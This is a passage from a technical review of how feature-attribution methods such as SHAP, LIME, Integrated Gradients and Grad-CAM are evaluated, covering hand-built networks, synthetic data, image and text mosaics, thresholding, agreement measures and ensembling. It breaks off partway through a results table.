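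The measure and the correction share a questionable assumption, that masking shouldn't change how often the model predicts each class. If a mask covers the tumour, "healthy" may be a reasonable prediction from what is left, but MCal still learns to reproduce the original answer, "tumour". Sufficiency improves when the model keeps its original prediction with few features visible, so part of the improvement may come directly from training the output to match that prediction. Comprehensiveness would be a useful additional check because it would show whether the corrected tumour score still falls when the tumour is masked.

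## Which methods find the right features when the answer is known?

Removal tests infer which features matter from how a model reacts to altered inputs. Researchers can instead construct a case where they already know which features matter and check whether attribution methods find them. Some build the answer into the model by setting its weights or structure. Others build it into the data and train a model on that, which is more realistic, but they can't be sure which features the model learned to use.

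### Networks with hand-set weights

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and paired each network with synthetic data. They ran seven explainer variants from Captum, a widely used software library, on 1,000 inputs per network. The table shows the mean squared difference from the correct attributions, averaged over five trials. Lower is better.

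| Explainer | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Meaningful zeros | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
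| LIME, plain | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| LIME, sparse | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.059 |

In the second column, a yes/no feature can cancel the effect of a continuous one. For example, a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has recently taken a fever drug. The hand-set network cancels the effect by pushing hidden neurons into the flat part of the ReLU, where the gradient-based methods give both features an attribution of zero. "Meaningful zeros" are inputs such as a heart rate of 0, which is very important to a diagnosis. Gradient times input gives such an input an attribution of zero because it multiplies the gradient by 0.

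Lee and colleagues suggest that Kernel SHAP and LIME do badly because they fit a linear model to a non-linear function. That can't be the whole explanation for Kernel SHAP, because its weighting recovers exact Shapley values for any function, given enough samples. The sampled Shapley method estimates the same values, and its error on OR was 0.010, compared with 0.352 for Kernel SHAP. Most of that gap probably comes from Kernel SHAP using too few samples.

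As the OR example showed, knowing the mechanism doesn't determine which attributions are correct. Lee and colleagues derived their ground-truth attributions by setting features to a reference value, usually 0. In the third column, a yes/no feature determines the weight of a continuous one. Exact Shapley values split this joint effect between the two features, so they won't match a ground truth that credits it to only one. The 0.073 may therefore reflect a different convention rather than a mistake.

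One test did expose a mistake in Captum's code for DeepLIFT. In another of the networks, some features add the same amount to every class's logit, so they cannot affect the probabilities. Every explainer ignored these features except DeepLIFT, which had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to how Captum normalised. DeepLIFT's inventors recommend explaining the logits and then normalising across classes, but Captum normalised only when explaining probabilities. Following their recommendation reduced the error to 0. Someone comparing explainers on real data would probably have concluded that DeepLIFT was a bad method.

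### Additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, avoid the dispute over how to split joint effects. Their models are sums of terms,

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

where each term $f_j$ uses only a small set of features $D_j$. The value of a term is its contribution. If a term uses $x_1$ and $x_2$, they add up the explainer's attributions for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and compare the sum with the term, so it doesn't matter how the explainer split it. Terms that share features may have to be compared as a group.

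One study tested SHAP, LIME and three other explainers on 2,000 randomly generated formulas and on models trained on four real datasets. On the three tabular datasets, SHAP's attributions were within a cosine distance of 0.003 of the true contributions, where 0 means the same direction. LIME's distances ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On the formulas, every explainer got worse as the number of features and interactions grew.

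SHAP's definition gave it an advantage here. If a term shares no features with other terms, the interventional Shapley values of its features sum to $f_j(x)$ minus the term's average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing, which gives exactly the right answer, so SHAP's only error on such terms comes from approximation. LIME returns slopes, which Carmichael and Scheirer multiply by the feature values. For $f = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the slope is 6 and the product is 18, while the true contribution is 9. LIME did poorly partly because of this conversion from slopes to contributions. It also failed to explain many of the larger formulas, so its averages on those formulas cover mostly the easier ones.

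### Synthetic data and the blame problem

When researchers put the answer into the data instead, they have to train a model and hope that it learns the intended rule. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated three such tasks, each with 20 features and three classes. Only the first five or six features affect the label. A formula gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding some noise. In the "sparse" task, for example, the scores are

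$$s_0 = \sin x_0 + x_1^2, \qquad s_1 = x_2x_3 + x_4, \qquad s_2 = \cos(x_0+x_1) + x_3^2.$$

The correct attributions are the slopes of the true class score multiplied by each feature's distance from its mean.

Katakam also proposes a new explainer, AGOP-IxG. It averages the outer products $g_i g_i^{\top}$ of the gradients on the training data into a matrix, keeps only the main directions of that matrix as $M_K$, and uses it to filter the gradient $g$ of the input being explained:

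$$\phi_j = (x_j - x_j')\,(g M_K)_j.$$

The table gives the average rank correlation with the correct attributions, followed by the share of the total attribution that went to irrelevant features.

| Explainer | Linear task | Sparse task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707; 0.066 | 0.516; 0.244 | 0.534; 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642; 0.160 | 0.511; 0.409 | 0.466; 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696; 0.172 | 0.358; 0.619 | 0.230; 0.629 |
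| Integrated Gradients | 0.559; 0.245 | 0.403; 0.453 | 0.432; 0.526 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521; 0.299 | 0.400; 0.461 | 0.431; 0.536 |

The correlations are low partly because many features tie in the correct ranking. In the linear task, 15 of the 20 features have a correct attribution of exactly 0. An explainer that orders the other five perfectly but gives these 15 slightly different small scores can't reach a correlation above 0.76. On the other two tasks, where 16 to 18 features tie, the limit is between 0.52 and 0.70. AGOP-IxG is therefore not far from the practical maximum.

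It is less clear why the other explainers scored low. A low score may mean that the explainer described the model wrongly, or that it correctly described a model that had learned something other than the intended rule. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this uncertainty the *blame problem* in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*.

Katakam's networks give reason to suspect the second. On the sparse and interaction tasks, they reached 100% accuracy on training data with noisy labels, but only about 85% on new data. They must have memorised some of the noise, and may have used the irrelevant features to do so. If they did, an explainer that shows those features being used is faithful to the network, while AGOP-IxG could hide their use because it discards weak gradient directions by design.

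The other reason is that a classifier compares classes. For an input of class 0 in the sparse task, the correct attribution of $x_3$ is 0 because $x_3$ doesn't appear in $s_0$. But $x_3$ raises the score of class 2, so a good network has to use it, and could do so by lowering the logit of class 0, since only differences between logits affect the prediction. If it does, an explainer that correctly gives $x_3$ a nonzero attribution loses points.

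Katakam scores only inputs that the network classified correctly, which helps, but a network can reach the right label using the wrong features. Akhavan Rahnama prefers to take the correct attributions from a simple model itself. In logistic regression, the log-odds of a class are a sum, $\sum_m w_m x_m$ plus a constant, and each term $w_m x_m$ can serve as the correct attribution. If an explainer also explains the log-odds and uses a zero reference, any mismatch with these terms is the explainer's error. Tests with hand-set networks and additive models use the same idea. As Akhavan Rahnama acknowledges, though, people developed explainers for models that are too complicated for attributions to be read directly from them, and success on a simple model may not carry over.

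### Objects pasted into scenes

Researchers can at least check what a trained image model relies on. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene to make 100,000 images. They trained two networks on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the second's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A pasted dog is therefore clearly more important to the first network than to the second, although its exact importance to either is unknown.

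A good attribution method should therefore give the dog higher attributions for the object network than for the scene network. Among the pixel-level methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. Guided backpropagation produced similar maps for both networks, with the dog's outline visible in each. Plain gradients also showed little contrast between the networks, but they did well on a second test, in which the scene network's attributions should be lower for the dog than for the scenery it covers.

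In a third test, Yang and Kim adjusted a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the network's output. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients still gave the dog much higher attributions than the scenery it covered, in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim count these as false positives, which may be too harsh because they kept only positive attributions. If some parts of the dog raise the score by 5 and others lower it by 5, the output stays the same, but a faithful map of positive contributions would still show the dog.

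### Mosaics of images and sentences

The researcher builds a mosaic from several complete inputs of different classes and computes attributions for one class. The attributions should fall on the part of the mosaic that belongs to that class. This test doesn't require boxes around objects, so the model can use the background too.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four photos in a square, using only photos the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The score is the share of positive attributions that falls on the correct photo. A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1.

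The blame problem returns if the photos share features. If the square contains two breeds of dog, for example, the fur of one may contribute to the score of the other. Rao and colleagues therefore built a version in which each photo is connected only to its own classifier output, so any attribution to a disconnected photo is the explainer's error. To make the test harder, they put photos of the same class in two opposite corners. Grad-CAM highlighted both, because it averages its gradients over the whole square and so loses the information about which photo was connected. Plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were nearly perfect.

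Those three methods passed easily because a disconnected pixel has a slope of zero. The test doesn't measure how they distribute attributions within the right photo, and Rao and colleagues call it a necessary condition rather than a sufficient one. In the ordinary, connected mosaic, the same three methods did poorly when applied to the pixels, spreading their positive attributions almost evenly over the four photos.

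LRP beat all the other methods on the connected mosaic, but only with suitable rules. Rao and colleagues varied a parameter $\gamma$ that gives extra weight to positive contributions. LRP localised poorly with $\gamma$ up to 0.01, but did well at every depth of the network with the usual value of 0.25 or with positive contributions only. They suspect that these rules preserve the signs that the attributions have near the output, where most methods localise well, but ignore negative contributions in earlier layers. The score counts only positive attributions, so ignoring negative contributions doesn't lower it. They also show that one can rewrite a network, without changing its output, so that LRP highlights pixels with no influence on that output.

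Much of Grad-CAM's lead over gradient methods in the connected mosaic came from the layer it explains. People usually apply it to the last convolutional layer, so it only has to explain the final step of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to that layer, both methods did about as well as Grad-CAM.

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, applied the idea to text. They joined two or four sentences, half of them from the target class, and used only sentences that the model classified correctly. Positive attributions belong in the target sentences and negative ones in the others. If $R$ is the total size of the attributions with the right sign for their sentence, and $W$ the total size of the rest, the score is

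$$\mathrm{TextFocus} = \frac{R}{R + W},$$

after dividing each sentence's attributions by its length. Guessing gives about 0.5, and so did a network with random weights.

| Explainer | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

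The models were versions of DistilBERT, a small, older language model. A perfect score isn't always possible, since a positive review can contain criticism. But that affects every explainer, so it can't be why four of them did no better than guessing.

Integrated Gradients came last in a similar test by Lee and colleagues. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. On the version that responded most reliably, occlusion put 100% of its attribution on the trigger word, sampled Shapley values 67%, LIME 37%, Kernel SHAP 13% and Integrated Gradients 4%. Lee and colleagues blame the straight path of Integrated Gradients, which passes through points between words that correspond to no text. The path also passes through such points in DistilBERT, where the method did very well, so the difference must also have another cause.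 One possible cause is the reference, which was an empty or blank token for Llama and a special "unknown" token for DistilBERT.

Occlusion's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the trigger is defined as the word whose removal stops the response, and occlusion measures the effect of removing words. On the less reliable version of the model, no explainer put more than 8% of its attribution on the trigger, and the scores alone can't show whether the explainers or the training caused this. Another way to create text with a known answer is to use sentence pairs that differ by a known sentiment edit.

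### Do explainers find what matters or what stands out?

A pasted dog or a bright shape is easy to see. An explainer that merely highlights edges would find it too, whatever the model had learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this possibility with 9,600 photos of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained convolutional networks on three versions of the data:

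- the watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, so it was informative;
- it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative;
- it never appeared.

The first group of networks did use the watermark. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats fell from 0.92 on similar data to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

Clark and colleagues then explained the same test photos with and without the watermark, using deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. They divided the average size of the attributions in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. For all three groups of networks, this ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple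 edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, showed a similar pattern.

Inverting the colour code, so that dark pixels have high values, left the photos' content and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered attributions in its area. The watermark's effect also reversed with Integrated Gradients for the networks trained with watermarks. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mainly on how much a feature stands out rather than on what the model learned.

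This is strong evidence against a common use of heatmaps. Someone who sees a highlighted watermark can't conclude that the model learned to associate it with dogs. The evidence that the heatmaps are unfaithful is weaker, because a feature can affect the output without being informative. Networks trained without watermarks may react strongly to them, and these networks did become less accurate on watermarked photos. Networks trained with uninformative watermarks may need the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the animal behind it. Measuring how much each network's score changed when the watermark was removed would have shown whether the attributions were wrong.

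The colour result also has a simpler explanation. With its default reference of zero, Integrated Gradients tends to give more attribution to pixels with high values, and the inverted code gives the bright watermark low values. The version of LRP whose results reversed is close to gradient times input, which has the same bias. The inversion therefore partly tests the choice of reference, which users can change.

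In other experiments, training clearly affected the attributions. Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks on shapes in front of textured backgrounds. When every shape was equally common on every background, 94% to 96% of the attribution fell on the shape. When some shapes appeared more often on certain backgrounds, making the background informative, the share dropped to between 50% and 53%. The shapes presumably stood out just as much in both cases. Perhaps the effect was larger than in the watermark study because these networks could rely on the background instead of the shape, while Clark and colleagues' networks still needed the animal.

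A benchmark whose targets stand out in the image can't show by itself that an attribution method's output depends on the model. Yang and Kim's comparison of two networks on the same images is a better design, because an edge detector, which ignores the model, would give both networks the same map and score zero.

### Turning a heatmap into a mask

Many localisation tests compare the heatmap with an outline of the object. The tester scales the attributions to run from 0 to 1, keeps the pixels above a threshold $\tau$, and measures the overlap with the outlined area $G$ by *intersection over union*:

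$$\mathrm{IoU}(\tau) = \frac{|A_\tau \cap G|}{|A_\tau \cup G|},$$

where $A_\tau$ is the set of pixels kept. The threshold can decide which explainer wins. Suppose the object has four pixels. Map A gives them 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and everything else 0. Map B gives them 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and also gives 0.8 to one pixel outside the object. At a threshold of 0.3, A scores 1 and B scores 0.6. At 0.7, A keeps only one pixel and falls to 0.25, while B stays at 0.6.

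Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found such a reversal on 500 photos of skin lesions, using a network that separates melanoma from other lesions. As a remedy, Aksoy proposes computing the overlap at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and taking the area under the resulting curve, called AUC-IoU. XRAI scored highest on that measure. It rates whole regions of an image instead of single pixels.

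| Explainer | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | AUC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Integrated Gradients, blurred reference path | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Integrated Gradients, guided path | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
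| Integrated Gradients, plain | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7, although its score does not change. The other explainers' scores fall as the threshold rises because fewer of their pixels meet it.

AUC-IoU removes the need to pick one threshold, but it still depends on how an explainer spreads its values between 0 and 1. In the four-pixel example, B gets the higher area, 0.52 against 0.49, even though only A ranks every pixel of the object above every other pixel. AUC-IoU favors flat maps with large areas of high values, which may have helped XRAI and LIME. A tester who cares only about the order of the pixels could instead keep the same number of pixels from every map, or use AUROC, which doesn't change when an explainer stretches or compresses its scale.

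When an attribution map highlights skin around the lesion, no threshold can show whether the method or the network is at fault, since the network may also use that skin. Aksoy's network missed 40% of the melanomas, so we can't safely assume it relied on the same areas a dermatologist would.

### Do results on toy models transfer?

Yang and Kim defend simple tests by arguing that an explainer that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, although passing doesn't guarantee success on real images. Carmichael and Scheirer argue similarly that an explainer that does poorly on additive models shouldn't be expected to do well on ordinary neural networks, which have more interactions.

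Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the data for each hand-set network. On the cancelling features, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 for the hand-set networks but 0.060 for the trained ones. They suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer slopes vanish. On OR, the error of gradient times input fell from 3.287 to 0.066. A hand-set network can be an unusually hard case because it puts all its behaviour into a few neurons.

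Success on synthetic tasks may not transfer to real data. AGOP-IxG had the highest rank correlation on all three of Katakam's synthetic tasks, but when Katakam used remove-and-retrain on two real datasets, it came last of five methods on one and third on the other. The differences were tiny, with all five areas under the accuracy curve within 0.010 of each other, and the test used one average ranking for each dataset instead of one per input. The test therefore doesn't refute the synthetic results, but it provides no evidence that the advantage carries over.

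A toy result transfers best when users can check whether its cause is also present in the real model or its data. For example, gradient times input misses features whose value of zero is meaningful, whatever the network, so users can check whether their data contain such zeros. A method's rank on a set of synthetic tasks doesn't identify a cause that users can check for.

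## When explainers agree, does that show they are right?

When the correct attributions are unknown, people often compare explainers with each other. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining models of brain recordings, averages the rank correlation over all pairs of explainers and treats a high average as a sign of robust results. That makes sense only if explainers tend to agree when they are right and disagree when they are wrong.

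### Six measures of agreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked data scientists what they count as disagreement and turned the answers into six measures. Four compare the k features with the largest absolute attributions from each explainer. The other two use any set of features the user cares about.

Suppose two explainers, A and B, score the five features of a loan application. A gives income 5, debt −4, savings 3, age 2 and job 1. B gives income −9, savings 6, debt −5, job 2 and age 1. The table uses $k=3$ for the first four measures and all five features for the last two. The final column shows each measure's average for two random rankings with random signs.

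| Measure | What it computes | A and B | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top $k$ that both explainers select | 1 | 0.6 |
| Rank agreement | share that both select and put in the same position | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Sign agreement | share that both select with the same sign | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share that both select with the same position and sign | 0 | 0.1 |
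| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over the chosen features | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Feature agreement is perfect here, even though the explainers disagree about whether income helped the applicant. The choice of features matters just as much. If only debt and savings were compared, rank correlation would be −1 and pairwise agreement would be 0. *MCIR* (2026) reports agreement on the top set and on the whole ranking separately, since the two can differ.

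### How often explainers disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought the sizes of attributions from different explainers were not directly comparable, which is why none of the six measures uses size directly.

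The team then compared plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and Kernel SHAP on four datasets. COMPAS (7 features, used to predict a defendant's risk score) and German Credit (20 features) are tables. The third dataset consists of news articles and the fourth of photos.

- On COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants when explaining a neural network. Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between these two groups was weaker.
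- On news articles, with $k=11$, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. LIME's rank correlation with the other explainers averaged 0.273, and Kernel SHAP's 0.113.
- On photos, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95 when they scored superpixels. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the contrast on photos may come from feature size. It may also come from the explainers, since the superpixel and pixel comparisons used different ones.

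Some of these figures are hard to interpret without a chance baseline. On COMPAS, the main comparison used the top 5 of 7 features. Two such sets must share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random rankings average 0.71. Krishna and colleagues count anything under 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement, so explainers that agree barely more than chance could avoid being counted as disagreeing. Rank agreement is more informative. For random rankings it averages $1/d$ for every $k$, but for the real explainers it fell as $k$ grew, which means they agreed more about the first few places than about the later ones.

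Not all of this disagreement is a defect, because plain gradients and Kernel SHAP compute different quantities, as Sarpong and Commey note. Some disagreement can also be sampling noise. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran Kernel SHAP on the same credit model with new random sets of 100 reference rows. The top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. So if another explainer's top feature differs from that of a single Kernel SHAP run, this is weak evidence of a real difference between the methods. Noise probably matters less in the study by Krishna and colleagues, who increased sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing much.

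### How practitioners choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, about half of whom had taken part in the interviews. Each saw five pairs of conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and said which one they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it, and gradient times input in 7.0% of the pairs that included that method.

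The most common reason for choosing one method over another (33%) was that it had better theory or a more recent paper. Another 32% of the reasons were that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Matching intuition is a test of plausibility. If a model relies on something it shouldn't, choosing by intuition favours the explanation that leaves it out.

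Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Another five (36%) had no clear way of deciding, and only two (14%) used measures such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues' finding that 86% of respondents used ad hoc rules or were unsure is based only on these fourteen people.

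### The case against agreement as evaluation

Researchers have also used agreement to judge new explainers. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights are poor explanations partly because they correlate weakly with gradients and with the effects of removing words. Others then presented higher correlations as evidence that their own versions of attention were more faithful. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues call this practice *agreement as evaluation* and argue that researchers should abandon it.

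Neely and colleagues compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two SHAP variants on five text datasets. Kendall's correlation between the explainers' rankings averaged 0.43 for an LSTM, an older type of language network, and 0.11 for DistilBERT. On one set of film reviews, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT fell from 0.87 for the LSTM to 0.05 for DistilBERT. If agreement measured faithfulness, at most one of the five explainers could be close to the truth on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues reject that conclusion because it assumes a single ideal ranking.

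A ranking describes only a small part of what a model does, so several rankings may be equally faithful. For the film-review model with "superb", "wonderful" and "funny", two rankings tie for the best possible deletion score, even though their rank correlation is −0.5.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) argue in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a decision, so when explainers disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. That follows if "importance" has one agreed meaning, but these explainers define it differently. If two estimates of the same Shapley values differ, at least one is inaccurate, but occlusion and Shapley values can differ on the OR function even when both are computed correctly.

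High agreement isn't reliable evidence either, because similar methods can share an error. Neely and colleagues left some pairs of methods out of their averages for a related reason. One of their SHAP variants is built on Integrated Gradients, and the two correlated at up to 0.97, mostly because of their common design. In the hand-set networks of the previous section, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input had exactly the same error on cancelling features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) also reports that explainers that correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 matched measured causal effects poorly.

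Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) argue in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* that an explainer that disagrees with most others is more likely to be unfaithful, because scientific findings are more credible when different methods confirm them. They warn, however, that some explainers correlate by design, which makes it hard to assemble a representative set.

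I think this warning is a decisive reason not to count votes in practice, as the OR function illustrates. Of the nine explainers in the first section's table, four give each feature 0 and four give each 0.5. The ninth is LIME, and its kernel width determines which of the two answers it gives, and therefore which answer has the majority.

Agreement can still help a user save compute. If two explainers nearly always give the same ranking on a given model, the user can run the one that needs less.

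### Near-tied features

A rank correlation counts every swap equally, including swaps between features with almost the same attribution. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the earlier study, shows heatmaps of one film review that look roughly alike and nearly all highlight the word "technically", yet their average Kendall correlation is 0.01.

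Jukić and colleagues give a cleaner example with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One explainer gives the first six words scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, and gives "great" 1.00. Another gives the first six the same scores in reverse order, and "great" 0.80. The explainers agree on which word ranks higher in the 6 pairs that include "great" and disagree in the other 15, so Kendall's correlation is $(6-15)/21 = -0.43$. They recommend Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line and is 0.99 in this example.

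They tested this on four text datasets with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and their SHAP variants. They also tried *tying*, which penalises the model during training when its internal representation of a word drifts far from the word's initial embedding. The ranges below cover the averages for the four datasets.

| Model | Kendall | Pearson | Kendall, with tying | Pearson, with tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
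| LSTM | 0.37–0.52 | 0.52–0.72 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.80–0.93 |
| DistilBERT | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.36 | 0.24–0.36 | 0.51–0.60 |

Jukić and colleagues take the higher Pearson values as a sign that Kendall's correlation was punishing trivial swaps. But Kendall's correlation is usually the smaller number even without near-ties. For two normally distributed variables with Pearson correlation $r$,

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r.$$

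On DistilBERT, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had Pearson correlations of 0.20 to 0.27. For normally distributed data, these would correspond to Kendall correlations of 0.13 to 0.17, but the measured Kendall correlations were 0.10 to 0.13. Attributions aren't normally distributed, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that near-ties explain a small part of the disagreement, and even the highest Pearson correlation is low.

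Pearson's correlation also has the opposite weakness, since one large attribution can dominate it. Without "great", the correlation in the example would be −1. Pearson's correlation suits users who care only about the few strongest features.

Tying raised agreement much more, usually with little loss of accuracy, but it did so by changing the model. The new model may be easier to explain, but the higher agreement can't show which explanation of the old model was right.

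Jukić and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that explainers agreed less on texts the model learned easily (Pearson 0.24 to 0.34) than on texts for which its predictions kept changing (0.36 to 0.50). They suspect that easy texts contain many sufficient clues, so small changes hardly affect the prediction. This resembles saturation in the OR function.

### How many features to compare

A fixed $k$ can also create disagreement. If a model relies on two words, a comparison of top-5 sets includes three words that hardly matter. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) therefore choose $k$ separately for each explainer and sentence. They select every word whose attribution is higher than both neighbours' and above the sentence's average.

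Their measure, agreement@k, is the average share of explainers that select each word, counting only words that at least one explainer selects. For two explainers, a word counts 1 if both select it and 0.5 if only one does, so the score runs from 0.5 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets). Two top-4 sets with two words in common score $(2 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.5)/6 = 0.67$.

The experiment used DistilBERT to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies or contradicts the second. People had marked an average of four important words per pair. The new rule mainly helped gradient times input and a version of Integrated Gradients that leaves out the final multiplication by the input. For gradient times input, the gain was 0.10 over a fixed $k$ of 1, but only 0.02 over a fixed $k$ of 4. Neither method improved over a fixed $k$ above 5.

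Even these gains may be due to chance, because the rule selected about seven words for these two explainers, and longer lists overlap more. Kamp and colleagues (2024) tested this by shuffling each explainer's attributions within the sentence. Gradient times input scored 0.59 for agreement with its own shuffled copy and 0.56 to 0.60 with the other explainers. For the Integrated Gradients version, the figures were 0.60 and 0.58 to 0.59. When they changed the cutoff to the average of only the positive attributions, the lists shrank to about three or four words, and every explainer agreed more with the others than with its shuffled copy.

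The same paper also measures agreement on phrases instead of words. In two-word phrases such as "the ships", plain gradients almost always selected the noun, while gradient times input selected "the" nearly half the time. Counting a phrase as selected if any of its words is selected removes such differences, and average agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.69. Kamp and colleagues see this as a real improvement because random selection scored 0.54 for words and 0.57 for phrases. But those baselines assume four selected words, and the explainers' lists were often longer. Most of the advantage of phrases disappears in comparison with the shuffled copies, which approximately keep the actual list lengths and scored 0.56 to 0.60 for words and 0.64 to 0.69 for phrases.

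### Combining explainers

If no single explainer is reliable, averaging several might cancel their errors. Suppose a correct attribution vector $\phi^*$ exists, and $\bar\phi$ is the average of $M$ explainers' vectors. Then

$$\|\bar\phi - \phi^*\|^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|\phi^{(m)} - \phi^*\|^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|\phi^{(m)} - \bar\phi\|^2.$$

If we average several explainers' attributions, the squared error of the average equals the explainers' mean squared error minus their mean squared difference from the average. Averaging therefore helps most when the explainers disagree, and it doesn't reduce an error they all share. The average can also be less accurate than the best single explainer.

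Combining explainers also raises practical difficulties. Without rescaling, the explainer with the largest numbers dominates the result. Attributions with opposite signs can cancel, and *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) acknowledges that its own averaging method gives 0 for attributions of $v$, $v$ and $-2v$. Voting on ranks avoids the problem of scale, but *WISCA* (2025) objects that it ignores how large each attribution is.

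*Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging and four voting rules on ten explainers. The simplest rule, the Borda count, gives each image patch points for its place in every ranking and adds them up. Reciprocal rank fusion does the same but gives much more weight to the top places. The Schulze and Kemeny–Young methods build a ranking from comparisons between pairs of patches.

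Voting rules have theoretical guarantees if each ranking $\pi$ is an independent, noisy copy of a true ranking $\pi^*$, with

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp\big(-\gamma\, d(\pi,\pi^*)\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the rankings and a larger $\gamma$ means less noise. Xu and colleagues combined either all the explanations or only the top $n$, using the smallest $n$ for which the distances fitted this formula. They then masked the 20 highest-ranked patches and measured how well ResNet-18, an image classifier, still performed. Lower is better.

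| Method | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, filtered | Skin lesions, all | Skin lesions, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single explainer | 0.34 | | 0.52 | |
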